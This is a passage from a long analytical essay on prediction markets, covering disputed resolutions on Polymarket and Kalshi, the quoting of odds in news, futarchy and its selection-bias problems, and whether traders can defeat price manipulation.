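A price also doesn't show a doubter the traders' reasons. In one of Alexander's examples, a Harvard epidemiologist gives a new virus a 70% chance of spreading to the United States, a Yale epidemiologist gives it 90%, and a conspiracy theorist gives it 0%. Alexander himself would guess 80%. If the price were 10 cents, he would conclude that the traders believed the conspiracy theorist, and he would buy. But if it were 70 cents, he could not tell whether they had good grounds for preferring the Harvard epidemiologist or had given the conspiracy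 theorist some weight. To find out, he would have to study the epidemiologists' arguments and credentials.

He replies that laypeople have to choose between experts anyway, and that the official bodies that might choose for them can fall under political control. This is a good reason for an undecided person to use the price. It is less likely to persuade someone who already has an opinion, because they can check the arguments in an expert's report but have to trust the market to accept its price.

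### Who decides what happened

Buyers get paid if the platform declares that the event happened, so the price is strictly a forecast of that declaration. If an event has a 90% chance and the platform gets one resolution in ten wrong, in either direction, the contract pays out 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, points out that a casual reader of the price cannot separate the chance of the event from the risk of a bad ruling.

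Kalshi has a member of staff decide whether the event meets the written rules, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a $750 bond, according to Cryptonewz (2025). If someone challenges the proposal, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on the answer. The votes stay secret until the poll closes, as DL News explains, and voters in the minority pay a penalty.

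The penalty gives people a reason to vote with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Alexander argues that the truth is still the natural answer for voters to settle on. If an attacker buys tokens and votes for a falsehood, everyone else can vote honestly and take the attacker's stake. Token holders also lose money if the public stops trusting the votes, because the tokens then lose value. This argument depends on voters expecting one another to be honest. Someone who expects a large holder to decide the vote has a financial reason to vote the same way.

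The most famous dispute was over a bet on whether President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit, which he had vowed not to do until the war was over. In May 2025 the UMA voters ruled that the outfit he wore to a meeting in Rome was not a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that he wore a similar outfit in June, and this time the BBC and Reuters called it a suit. The contract first resolved "yes" and then, after a challenge, "no". One bettor called it the biggest scam in Polymarket's history and accused large UMA holders of rigging the vote, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

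Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that 93% of the voting power backed "no", in a market with a total volume of $242 million. But votes are weighted by tokens and voters are penalized for being in the minority, so this does not show that 93% of people thought the jacket was not a suit. Alexander thinks the case was ambiguous. He quotes a menswear writer who said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

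He considers the Ukraine mineral deal the only genuine breakdown among the disputes he describes. In February 2025 the United States and Ukraine seemed to have agreed on a deal, but the UMA voters decided that it did not count, and the deal soon fell apart. In March a group of people holding "yes" contracts tried again while Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the likely result, and "yes" won with 99%.

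Web3 Is Going Just Great reports in *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* that the market had $7 million in it, and blames one large token holder for the result. Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected but denied that it was a "market failure" that called for refunds.

The Venezuela dispute was about the definition of an invasion. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed the country and captured President Nicolás Maduro, and the United States announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket's rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the contract resolved "no". Alexander considers this a fair reading of the rules. But anyone who had used the price to judge whether the United States would attack was relying on a market about a narrower question.

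Kalshi's system has problems of its own. Its contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the preliminary number, so people who had bet on the correct one lost.

Alexander defends the platforms by pointing out how rarely things go wrong. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, so a few bad cases are no surprise. DL News likewise reports that UMA has settled thousands of disputes without incident. This is a good answer to the charge that the platforms routinely cheat their customers, but a weaker defence of the claim that prices are canonical, because most of those markets are on things like sports results that nobody disputes. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace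 bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that traders in the contract were arguing in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement was "permanent". *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit the following month, which alleged that Polymarket's whole process for settling the truth was open to manipulation.

More detailed rules would prevent some disputes. They would also take the contract further from the question the public is asking, and Alexander admits that nobody can write rules for every possible case.

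### Odds in the news

In 2022 Alexander urged journalists to quote market prices. They could write that the markets gave Ukraine a 12% chance of retaking Donetsk by winter, instead of writing that experts were increasingly sceptical that it could. Many outlets now have commercial reasons to quote prices. Kalshi has deals with CNN, CNBC and the Associated Press, and Polymarket has deals with Substack and with Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*.

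Reiss, a co-founder of the Media and Democracy Project, calls the use of prediction markets in news coverage "casino journalism" in *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism*. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* story from 30 March 2026 about Polymarket's odds that American forces would enter Iran within a month. He complains that it contained only the odds and a link to Polymarket, and read like an advertisement for the paper's partner. He argues that even accurate odds do harm, because they take space from reporting on what candidates and policies would do. He also fears for reporters' independence, since bettors have already threatened a journalist whose story could decide a contract.

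Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replies that the markets are very good at "surfacing truth to people". Reiss's example also differs from what Alexander recommended, which was mostly a sentence or a paragraph of odds in an ordinary article. A reader of a story about a new cancer drug is better off knowing that the drug has a 15% chance of approval.

The money in these deals is harder to defend. Vincent calls them "paid sourcing" in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, although he also says it is unclear who pays whom. A canonical price appeals partly because nobody chose it to suit an agenda. Readers have less reason to believe this when an outlet has an undisclosed contract with the exchange whose odds it prints.

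Vincent also objects to showing odds next to polls on screen. A candidate with 60% in a poll taken just before a two-way race is heading for a landslide, but one whose contract costs 60 cents should lose four times out of ten. Broadcasters could fix this by explaining the difference in one line.

### Whether odds decide who is a serious candidate

A price can also affect the event it forecasts. If donors and reporters take low odds to mean that a candidate has no chance, they may withhold money and coverage, and the candidate then does worse. In *The Viability Trap*, Hurt sees an example in the 2026 race for governor of California. When Eric Swalwell withdrew, a prediction market framed the race as a contest between Katie Porter and Tom Steyer and gave Xavier Becerra little chance. Becerra polled at 4% on 5 April, had 13% among Democrats within days of Swalwell's exit, and led the field by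 20 April.

Becerra is a strange example for her argument, because his low odds did not stop him. Hurt replies that he had to spend time and money overcoming an impression that voters never created. That may be true, but she gives no evidence that donors or editors ignored him because of the odds, and his 4% in the polls would have put them off anyway. We also cannot use his case to test whether the trap exists if either success or failure would count as proof of it.

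Nechepurenko gives a more careful version of this claim. He expects odds to influence donors, party leaders and journalists much more than ordinary voters, for whom the evidence is mixed. After Joe Biden's debate with Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day, and party leaders and reporters began discussing them. But those people had also watched the debate and seen the polls. Nechepurenko accepts that nobody has separated the effect of the odds from other influences or knows how large it is.

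It isn't even clear whether high odds help or hurt the favourite. They may attract people who want to back a winner, but they may also make the favourite's supporters complacent and alarm the other side. Bettors gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the Brexit referendum, and it lost. Complacency among Remain supporters could have contributed, or the forecast could just have been wrong.

Defenders of markets can also reply that polls and pundits have the same effects. Commentators decided which candidates were "viable" long before Polymarket existed, and Vincent cites research suggesting that probability forecasts built from polls can reduce turnout by making the result look too certain. Banning the markets would not change this. But the effect may still be harmful, and markets could add to it. Nechepurenko argues that Polymarket had its greatest public influence in the summer of 2024,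 when trading was thinner and small orders moved the price more than by October.

He adds that the most visible platform, Polymarket, was also the least accurate. In one comparison of markets on the 2024 elections, PredictIt was right 93% of the time, Kalshi 78% and Polymarket 67%. But the platforms listed different questions, and PredictIt scored worse than its larger rivals on the presidency.

### "Prediction laundering"

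*Prediction Laundering* (Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) argues that the single number is misleading even when nobody tampers with it. The paper adapts an idea from the philosopher John MacFarlane, who used "knowledge laundering" for cases where a tentative claim is passed on without its doubts and the recipient takes it as settled. On its account, Polymarket similarly removes the doubts behind bets when it turns them into a single number.

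The company's staff first choose which questions people can bet on, which excludes anything too vague to settle. The price then combines informed forecasts, hunches, and bets made as insurance. The main page does not show whether thousands of people or a few rich traders moved the price. After the question is resolved, the page shows a plain "yes" or "no", even if the result followed days of argument.

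Rohanifar and colleagues spent four months observing the platform and its users' discussions, and interviewed 27 people as they looked through its pages. One said once she saw a number attached to an outcome, it stopped feeling like an opinion and felt more like "real truth", although she knew the number came from guesses and incentives. Another said he would bet against his own candidate so that the candidate's loss would hurt less, but worried that others would read his bet as a prediction.

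The interviews show that some people react to prices in this way, but not how many. Rohanifar and colleagues say that their sample does not represent Polymarket's users or the novices who see the odds only in the news. These novices matter most to their argument, since they are the ones supposed to mistake a bet for a fact when its origin is hidden.

Alexander's FAQ addresses the concern that companies buying contracts as insurance will distort prices. If a company pushes a contract from 50 to 90 cents to protect itself, other traders can profit by pushing the price back, and the company still gets its protection. Large traders don't necessarily make prices less accurate either, if accuracy depends on a small informed minority.

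They are a bigger problem for anyone who presents the price as public opinion. Vincent notes that a price weights beliefs by the money behind them. Suppose ten people with $100 each put the chance of an event at 80%, and one person with $9,000 puts it at 40%. Their average opinion is 76%, but the average weighted by money is 44%. The lower figure may well be the better forecast, but ten of the eleven people think the event is much more likely than that.

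Rohanifar and colleagues want platforms to show when a few accounts dominate a market, let people mark their bets as insurance, and keep a record of each dispute beside the final result. Traders would have little reason to label their bets honestly. The other two proposals would help a sceptical reader judge how much to trust a price, and they look practical, since Polymarket's trades are already on a public blockchain.

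## Whether accurate odds improve public reasoning and decisions

Even accurate and widely trusted odds help only when they bear on a choice somebody faces and differ enough from that person's own guess to change the decision. Suppose a shipping company can reroute a tanker for $1 million, but will lose $4 million if it keeps to the usual route and a war closes that route. Rerouting makes sense once the chance of closure is above 25%. If the company had guessed 5% and then reads a market price of 20%, it knows more than before but still sends the tanker the usual way. If it reads 40%, it reroutes and saves $600,000 on average.

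### Why Alexander does not "feel revolutionized"

Alexander used to write that big markets on world events would revolutionise society. In January 2026 he noted on Astral Codex Ten that such markets now existed, but added, "I don't feel revolutionized." Several thousand people had put $6 million into a contract on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be out of power by the end of the month. The contract implied a 20% chance. Alexander had no complaint about the prices and was glad to have that figure while everyone was arguing about the protests in Iran, but he couldn't see how it led to a better society.

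Alexander considered four explanations. People may not have caught on yet, since articles about the protests left out the market price even though any reader would want to know whether the regime might fall. Probabilities may matter only a little, because a State Department official who learns that the chance is 40% rather than 20% might change plans only slightly. Society may have improved without anyone noticing, if fewer people now insist that the protests are certain to succeed or certain to fail. Or the exchanges may list the wrong questions. Alexander's own list of questions that important disagreements depend on included whether the AI boom is a bubble, whether building more homes lowers rents, and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Some of these take many years to answer, some depend on a choice that nobody has made yet, and some are hard to resolve.

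Alexander calls the third explanation very optimistic, and he has no evidence for it. The first is less convincing now that CNN and Dow Jones have deals with the exchanges. The other two are easier to investigate because anyone can look at which markets the exchanges list and ask who would act on the odds.

### What 194,000 markets are about

Dan Schwarz did this for his 2026 essay in Asterisk. He considers himself an optimist about prediction markets and set up Google's current internal one. He also runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has a stake in a rival product.

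Schwarz collected every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, about 194,000, and added some older Kalshi markets for comparison. He excluded categories he considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and company earnings, which left 13,500. He used his company's software to sort these by the kind of benefit they might bring, adjusting the criteria until he was satisfied. This left 6,797 markets, about 3.5% of the original number, that could be useful if they were accurate and had the right audience.

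| Possible benefit | Markets | Total volume | What dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Wars and other geopolitical risks |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | American interest rates (85% of volume) |
| Planning around policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few famous questions |
| Holding leaders to their claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files (two-thirds of volume) |
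| Producing new information | Dozens on AI | $25 million on AI | Which company has the best model |

The selection depends heavily on Schwarz's judgement. He left out election results because polls already give good odds, and because he doubts that anyone would act differently if the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate were 45% rather than 41%. A company whose taxes depend on who controls Congress might act differently, although the 2026 results suggest that it could get nearly the same odds from a public model.

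Schwarz found that demand was healthiest for contracts used to monitor risks, such as whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday or whether an American bank will fail by the end of the month. They include 199 conflict markets that settle daily or weekly and so provide a running measure of escalation. He thinks energy traders and shipping companies gained the most from such prices during the 2026 Iran war. Oil futures also react to war, but their prices reflect many risks at once, whereas a price on one danger can help a company decide whether to keep a shipment away from it. This is plausible, but Schwarz doesn't name a company that changed its plans.

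He found no sign that the markets reveal risks before they appear in the news. Collier's interview with him, *Behind the scenes*, records that he had first listed "early warning" as a benefit, because he learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. Asterisk's editors persuaded him that Kalshi and Polymarket were very unlikely to provide such warnings. A subject must already be well known to attract enough traders to produce an accurate price.

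In 2021 Kalshi tried the sort of public-health market that academics had recommended, listing weekly questions on vaccination and COVID cases. These drew an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December, and cases did exceed that number. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the forecasts.

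In three of the other categories, Schwarz thinks the heavily traded markets are accurate but sees no evidence that people act on them or should. Markets on interest rates and inflation mostly duplicate futures prices and professional economists' forecasts, but they react sooner. During the Iran war, the *Financial Times* could report within days that the odds of inflation at 2.8% or more had passed 90%.

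The policy category is also less useful than its volume suggests. Nearly half the money was bet on a possible government shutdown, a ban on TikTok, and whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve. Schwarz rates 196 tariff markets, worth $144 million, most highly. When tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145%, importers badly needed to know whether they would last. For most of the summer of 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance of an agreement before the deadline at 60–80%, and the two governments reached one shortly before it.

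Accountability markets can also be informative. In June 2025, when President Trump said he was considering an attack on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, but traders gave a 58% chance of strikes that week. But most accountability markets are speculation about the Epstein files or bets on whether Trump will do what he says.

Schwarz wants new information about AI more than about any other subject, and he thinks plenty of other people want it too. But Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model cover too short a period to help anyone choose a supplier, and they resolve by a public vote on chatbots' answers, which experts do not consider a credible measure.

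Schwarz counted markets, money and mentions in the news, but did not measure decisions. Officials and traders who use a price have little reason to announce it, so he may have missed some benefits. His data are better evidence for Alexander's fourth explanation, that the exchanges rarely list questions whose answers people would act on. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks over more than ten years, but according to Schwarz institutions have barely used them, which suggests that a lack of accuracy is not the obstacle.

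### More money, but not on the useful questions

Advocates expected accuracy to improve as more money came in. Trading in Schwarz's useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and has since run at about $466 million. The average per market fell from $2.3 million to $1 million, because the number of markets roughly doubled while total trading fell slightly. The median fell from $81,000 to $42,000. The markets' accuracy improved until early 2025 and then leveled off. It has since slipped slightly, but the decline could be due to chance.

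Schwarz tested whether volume makes prices more accurate by comparing prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled with the eventual outcomes. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more volume were more accurate. This was true on both exchanges and for both useful and useless questions. In shorter markets he found no statistically significant relationship. That doesn't prove there is none, but it raises some doubt about the view of Kalshi's Tarek Mansour, who presents liquidity and accuracy as a pair.

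Schwarz suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining subjects that attract badly informed bettors, and that experts take time to arrive. He also suggests that a few people betting thousands of dollars each are not a crowd. This fits poorly with the evidence that a small minority of skilled accounts keeps Polymarket's prices accurate.

Writing better questions would be the easiest improvement. When Collier asked Schwarz what he would tell the exchanges, Schwarz said that many interesting questions also draw plenty of bets, so the exchanges could please their customers and inform the public at the same time. He thinks a question is good if forecasters keep changing their minds as they research it. On a trivial question, half an hour of reading brings all good forecasters to the same answer. Alexander has long asked for a real-money site where users write the questions and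 earn a share of the trading. Polymarket has told him that regulation stands in the way, that badly written questions would hurt its reputation, and that it always has something more important to do.

Schwarz hopes that odds in headlines will change how people think, even if few act on any particular price. He argues that nobody can make sense of "58%" without thinking about probability. But at least one person Rohanifar and colleagues interviewed treated such numbers as close to fact.

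### Whether forecasting deserves charitable money

Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, criticizes forecasting more broadly in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He estimates that effective altruists have spent close to $100 million and thousands of person-years of work on forecasting, including tournaments and software as well as markets. He can point to results from other causes, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, but he knows of almost no forecast that demonstrably improved an important decision.

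Abramovitch compares forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose fans look for problems it might solve. If forecasts were very useful, he argues, donors would mostly fund teams of forecasters and subsidies for important questions, but they have mostly funded platforms. A donor can reasonably back several long shots, hoping that one succeeds, but must also stop backing those that fail. He suspects that donors keep funding forecasting because it is part of rationalist culture, a game in which people get to be right when others are wrong and moving a price from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world.

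Some donors already had doubts. When Open Philanthropy launched its forecasting programme in 2024, a comment on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* described the platforms Open Philanthropy had funded as underwhelming for the money. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, but it still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other programmes.

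The longest reply to Abramovitch's post came from Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the main recipients of the money. He says the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but that he cannot publish most of the details. His one public example is an early tournament in which forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon master most existing tests of their abilities. Coefficient Giving told the institute that this prediction played a part in its decision to fund better tests. Rosenberg thinks it fairer to compare forecasting with think tanks, whose effects are also hard to trace, than with malaria nets, but he admits that its impact has been "far from the dream".

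Donors who can see the confidential evidence may be right to trust it, but nobody else can check it. A staff member at the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, said the group earns most of its income from organisations that pay for help with their own decisions. This is more convincing evidence because these clients are spending their own money, though they can be wrong about what helps them.

The economist Eva Vivalt gave the most concrete example of a useful forecast. Researchers planning an experiment must estimate the size of the effect to decide how many participants they need. If the true effect is half what they expected, they need about four times as many. Vivalt says she would no longer run an experiment without forecasts of the effect size. In her data, averaging several people's forecasts cuts the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by about 60%,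 leaving about 16% of the original. Five forecasts are enough to get much of the benefit of averaging. She is also planning a randomised trial of whether forecasts change decisions, which would provide the evidence Abramovitch wants.

A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, himself a superforecaster, agreed that enthusiasm had exceeded the evidence. He knows of no important institution that would respond differently to 63% and 65%. But when he looked into a grant to a security think tank, almost everyone he spoke to valued the process of forecasting more than the forecast itself. Staff had to ask a precise question, find out where they disagreed, and break their reasoning into steps that others could check. If he is right, much of the benefit goes to the people who make the forecast. This supports teaching forecasting inside a ministry, but it gives little support to public markets,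 because their appeal was that outsiders could read the odds without doing this work.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that steam engines and light bulbs also failed for decades before they succeeded. But many other inventions failed for decades and never succeeded, so the comparison doesn't help a donor tell whether forecasting will. Abramovitch's case is strongest against grants for another general platform, especially now that Kalshi and Polymarket can raise billions from investors. It is much weaker against paying for a forecast that somebody has asked for and intends to use.

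### Decision markets and futarchy

A decision market ties prices to a choice from the start by using a pair of markets to estimate a result under each of two options. Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of whether moving troops would lead to war. Suppose a contract paying $1 if the troops move costs 30 cents, and one paying $1 only if they move and war follows costs 6 cents. Traders then put the chance of war if the troops move at 6/30, or 20%. If the matching contracts for leaving the troops where they are cost 70 cents and 7 cents, the estimated chance of war in that case is 10%. An exchange can get the same estimates more simply by letting people bet on war under each option and refunding bets on the option the government does not choose.

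Under Hanson's proposed system of government, futarchy, prediction markets would determine which policies are adopted. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, describes three steps: citizens decide democratically what they want and how to measure it, traders bet on how each policy would affect that measure, and the government adopts the policy with the best price. Because the government would have to follow the market, nobody would need to persuade officials to consult the odds.

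Alexander calls decision markets the strongest case for prediction markets being revolutionary. If everyone trusted market prices on how the economy would do under each candidate, voters could stop arguing about that and argue about what they want. Such prices would also address some of the questions on his list that ordinary contracts miss. But a price that correctly forecasts what will happen if a candidate wins may still be wrong about what the candidate would cause.

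The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares these markets to observational studies in medicine in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, so a trader betting on a stranger's survival should want to know the stranger's level. But people with high levels also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only slightly, if at all. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), by another blogger, had already explained how mistaking correlation for causation could lead a futarchy to choose the wrong policy.

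### The oil example

Alexander works through the problem on Astral Codex Ten with invented numbers. A Republican is president, and there is a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil before the next election. Oil would make the economy grow faster under either party. It would also put voters in a good mood, which would help the Republicans win.

| | No oil (75% chance) | Oil (25% chance) |
|---|---|---|
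| Growth if the Democrats win | 5% | 10% |
| Growth if the Republicans win | 2% | 7% |
| Democrats' chance of winning | 50% | 10% |
| Republicans' chance of winning | 50% | 90% |

The Democrats are better for growth by 3 points whether or not there is oil, so an ideal pair of markets would show a 3-point gap.

Overall, the Republicans win 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9). Oil is present in 0.225 of that 0.6, or 37.5% of their wins. The Democrats win 40% of the time, and oil is present in only 0.025 of that 0.4, or 6.25% of their wins. A trader who knows all this will price the two markets as follows:

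Growth if the Republicans win = 0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 7% = 3.875%

Growth if the Democrats win = 0.9375 × 5% + 0.0625 × 10% = 5.3125%

The prices show a gap of about 1.4 points, less than half the true effect, even though the traders have correctly predicted growth after each result. The gap is too small because a Republican win is partly a sign that there is oil.

In Alexander's example, oil adds 5 points to growth and the markets still favour the Democrats, the better party. Oil is 31.25 percentage points more common among Republican wins than among Democratic ones, so if it adds k points to growth, the Democrats' lead in the markets is 3 − 0.3125k. Once k is above 9.6, the markets favour the Republicans, although the Democrats are still 3 points better.

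His solution is a second pair of markets, in which people bet today on what the first two prices will be on the day before the election. By then everybody will know about the oil. If there is none, the first pair will stand at 5% for the Democrats and 2% for the Republicans, and if there is some, at 10% and 7%. The second pair pays out on those prices whoever goes on to win, so both of its markets give oil the same 25% weight:

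Forecast of the Republican price = 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 7% = 3.25%

Forecast of the Democratic price = 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 6.25%

The gap is now exactly 3 points. Alexander was unsure whether the method would still work if one party were better at managing a boom and the other at managing a slump. It does, because the second pair averages the parties' effects over the possible situations, weighted by probability.

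The method removes only the influences that traders know about just before the vote. Alexander imagines an economy that is improving before any statistics show it. Each voter notices only their own good fortune and becomes more likely to vote Republican. The boom becomes visible only after the election, so the Republican price would still be too high on the last day, and the second pair would predict that inflated price. He considers this example far-fetched, and it may be for a national election.

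A market's estimate of what would follow a decision can reflect what the decision reveals as well as what it causes, and this problem is much more serious when one person makes the decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines traders estimating the risk of nuclear war if Trump sends the American military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The public wants to know whether fighting between American and Russian forces might escalate. But the order would also show that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. Traders don't learn his mood until he decides, so using the price from the day before doesn't separate the two risks.

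Alexander's method also needs four active markets, when it was already hard to attract enough traders to one, and refunds make conditional bets unattractive. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader correctly thinks it should cost 80, but there is an even chance that the exchange will cancel the bet. The trader expects a profit of 30% on the stake, while five years in a savings account at 4% would earn about 22% without any risk.

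### When the prices make the decision

Hanson knew about this problem from the beginning, and the 2002 slides list it as "decision selection bias". He says in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that it arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and then influences the decision. His post *Decision Selection Bias* therefore recommends that the prices settle the decision directly, or that the decision-makers also trade and so reveal what they know. The organisers should also announce exactly when they will read the prices.

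Dynomight replies that a bias can remain even when the prices determine the decision, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. For each coin, people buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

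Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B is worth more. If traders find out that B always lands tails, the contract's price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. If they find out that B always lands heads, buyers will win for certain. Because the refund protects buyers if B always lands tails, people will pay well over 59 cents for the contract.

Manifold user Bolton Bailey tried this, with a rule that he would reveal the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. Traders soon pushed coin B's price up to about 90%. Hanson accepts that the price was badly biased, but points out that the bias disappeared after the reveal, before anyone had to choose. Dynomight responds with a version in which either the reveal or the final decision may come on any day, at random. Hanson agrees that this price would be biased right up to the decision, and advises, "Don't do that."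 He says an organisation that doesn't know when it will decide should hold a fresh market before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options.

The Manifold newsletter compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which designers of a republic must guard against but which doesn't discredit republics. The comparison is fair in the case of the coins, since someone had to build that trap deliberately. The newsletter also reports that Manifold's users beat an opponent 4–3 at rock paper scissors by following conditional markets, but random moves would win such a match half the time.

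*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders' beliefs about when a policy would be approved can bias the market's estimate of its effects. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, and everyone knows it would be a waste of money. If traders believe the market would approve the bull only when the economy is strong, they will expect high welfare if it is approved and low welfare if it is rejected. Approval then gets the better price, and the government builds the bull. A bailout could be rejected for the opposite reason, because traders would see approval as a sign of a coming crisis.

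The argument is hard to dismiss, because each trader lacks some of what the others know and can infer part of it from the final price. But it depends on traders sharing a belief about what approval means, and nobody has shown how often they would. The essay's best real example is Ford, which in the mid-2000s let employees bet on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Traders were far too optimistic about the features with low prices, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test an idea only if it had some merit. The essay calls this evidence circumstantial.

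Random choices would remove the bias, as randomised trials do in medicine. Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. This would give a fair estimate of what happens without a policy, but he says it could leave a bias in the estimate of what happens with it. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that a little randomness hardly weakens the link between approval and a strong economy. If bets counted only in the random cases, the estimates would be sound until somebody acted on them. But if one case in a hundred were decided at random, a company bidding for a government contract could pay to hold up its own price and would almost always get its money back.

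Changing how the contracts pay doesn't help either. Dynomight proves that no payout rule can make traders always bid their true estimate if the exchange refunds them whenever the final price is too low. Two traders who agree about what will happen if the bet goes ahead will bid the same amount even if they disagree about what would have happened otherwise, so the price cannot show their disagreement. Dynomight still wants more of these markets, as long as people treat them like observational studies, as one piece of evidence to read with suspicion.

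Forecasters who do not trade can avoid part of the problem, since a minister can ask them what a policy would cause. Rosenberg says that decision-makers often find such forecasts the most helpful kind, and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them. But the minister can follow only one policy, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

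## Whether markets can be manipulated

If officials, donors and newspapers act on a market's odds, some people will want to distort them. A campaign could buy contracts on its own candidate to make him look like the favourite, which is price manipulation. Settlement manipulation means tampering with whatever decides the payout, such as the map used to settle a bet on a war. Rationalists usually reply that other traders will correct a false price because they can profit from it, but this applies only to price manipulation.

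### A false price as a gift

In his FAQ on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes testing this reply on Manifold, in a market on whether Austin Chen, the site's founder, would be charged with a felony. There was no reason to expect a charge, and the price stood at 5%. Alexander spent $200 in play money to push it to 95%. Within an hour, other users noticed and brought it back to 5%.

Alexander's larger example is a rich person who spends $100 million betting that the climate will not be warmer in 2030, until the price implies only a 1% chance of warming. Alexander would immediately bet $10,000 on warming and expect to collect $1 million. He thinks the news would reach the front page of Reddit, and that if ordinary people couldn't raise enough money to correct the price, Goldman Sachs could.

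The arithmetic is even more favourable to the other bettors than he suggests. To hold the price at 1 cent, the manipulator has to put up 99 cents against every cent bet on warming. The $100 million covers about 101 million contracts, so the other bettors need only about $1 million to exhaust it.

A smaller distortion is much harder to correct. Suppose the true chance is 50% and the manipulator spends the same $100 million buying contracts at 55 cents. That pays for about 182 million contracts, and the traders on the other side must put up 45 cents for each, or almost $82 million. They can expect a return of about 11%, but they have an even chance of losing all the money they bet. They must also be confident that the true chance is 50% and not 55%. Alexander's reply therefore works only if traders know roughly what the odds should be, have enough money to correct the price, and can do so before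 anyone relies on it.

### Why Hanson welcomes manipulators

Matthew Yglesias objected to prediction markets on climate change because coal and oil interests could afford to lose money on them if a misleading price weakened support for clean-energy laws. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that such manipulators would be good for the market. He argued that they lose money to people who know more, as other uninformed traders do, and that the chance to win this money encourages research, which makes the price more accurate on average.

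Hanson separates this average effect from the effect of a particular trade. If a manipulator buys a contract and nobody else changes their plans, the price rises, because other traders can't tell whether the buyer knows something. Accuracy improves only because traders expect manipulators and prepare for them. He concedes that this is not "an absolute guarantee".

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, put the argument into a standard model of trading. Their manipulator wants the price to reach a target, and the harm to the manipulator from missing it grows with the square of the gap, so missing by 10 points is four times as bad as missing by 5. Other traders don't know the exact target, but they can allow for its average, so the average doesn't affect prices. For instance, if they expect a campaign to add about 4 points, they sell until that increase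 is gone. The remaining uncertainty about the target acts like random trading, which raises informed traders' profits and can make prices more accurate on average.

This is a good answer for somebody deciding whether to set up a market, but it is less reassuring for somebody who has to act on a single day's price, since a manipulator may have moved that price.

### Laboratory markets

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested the idea in a 2006 experiment, which *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) summarises. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew the second, so together they had enough information to identify the correct amount. The experimenters then gave some traders a reason to push prices up by offering them a bonus that depended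 on the median price. The other traders knew which way these traders would push and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

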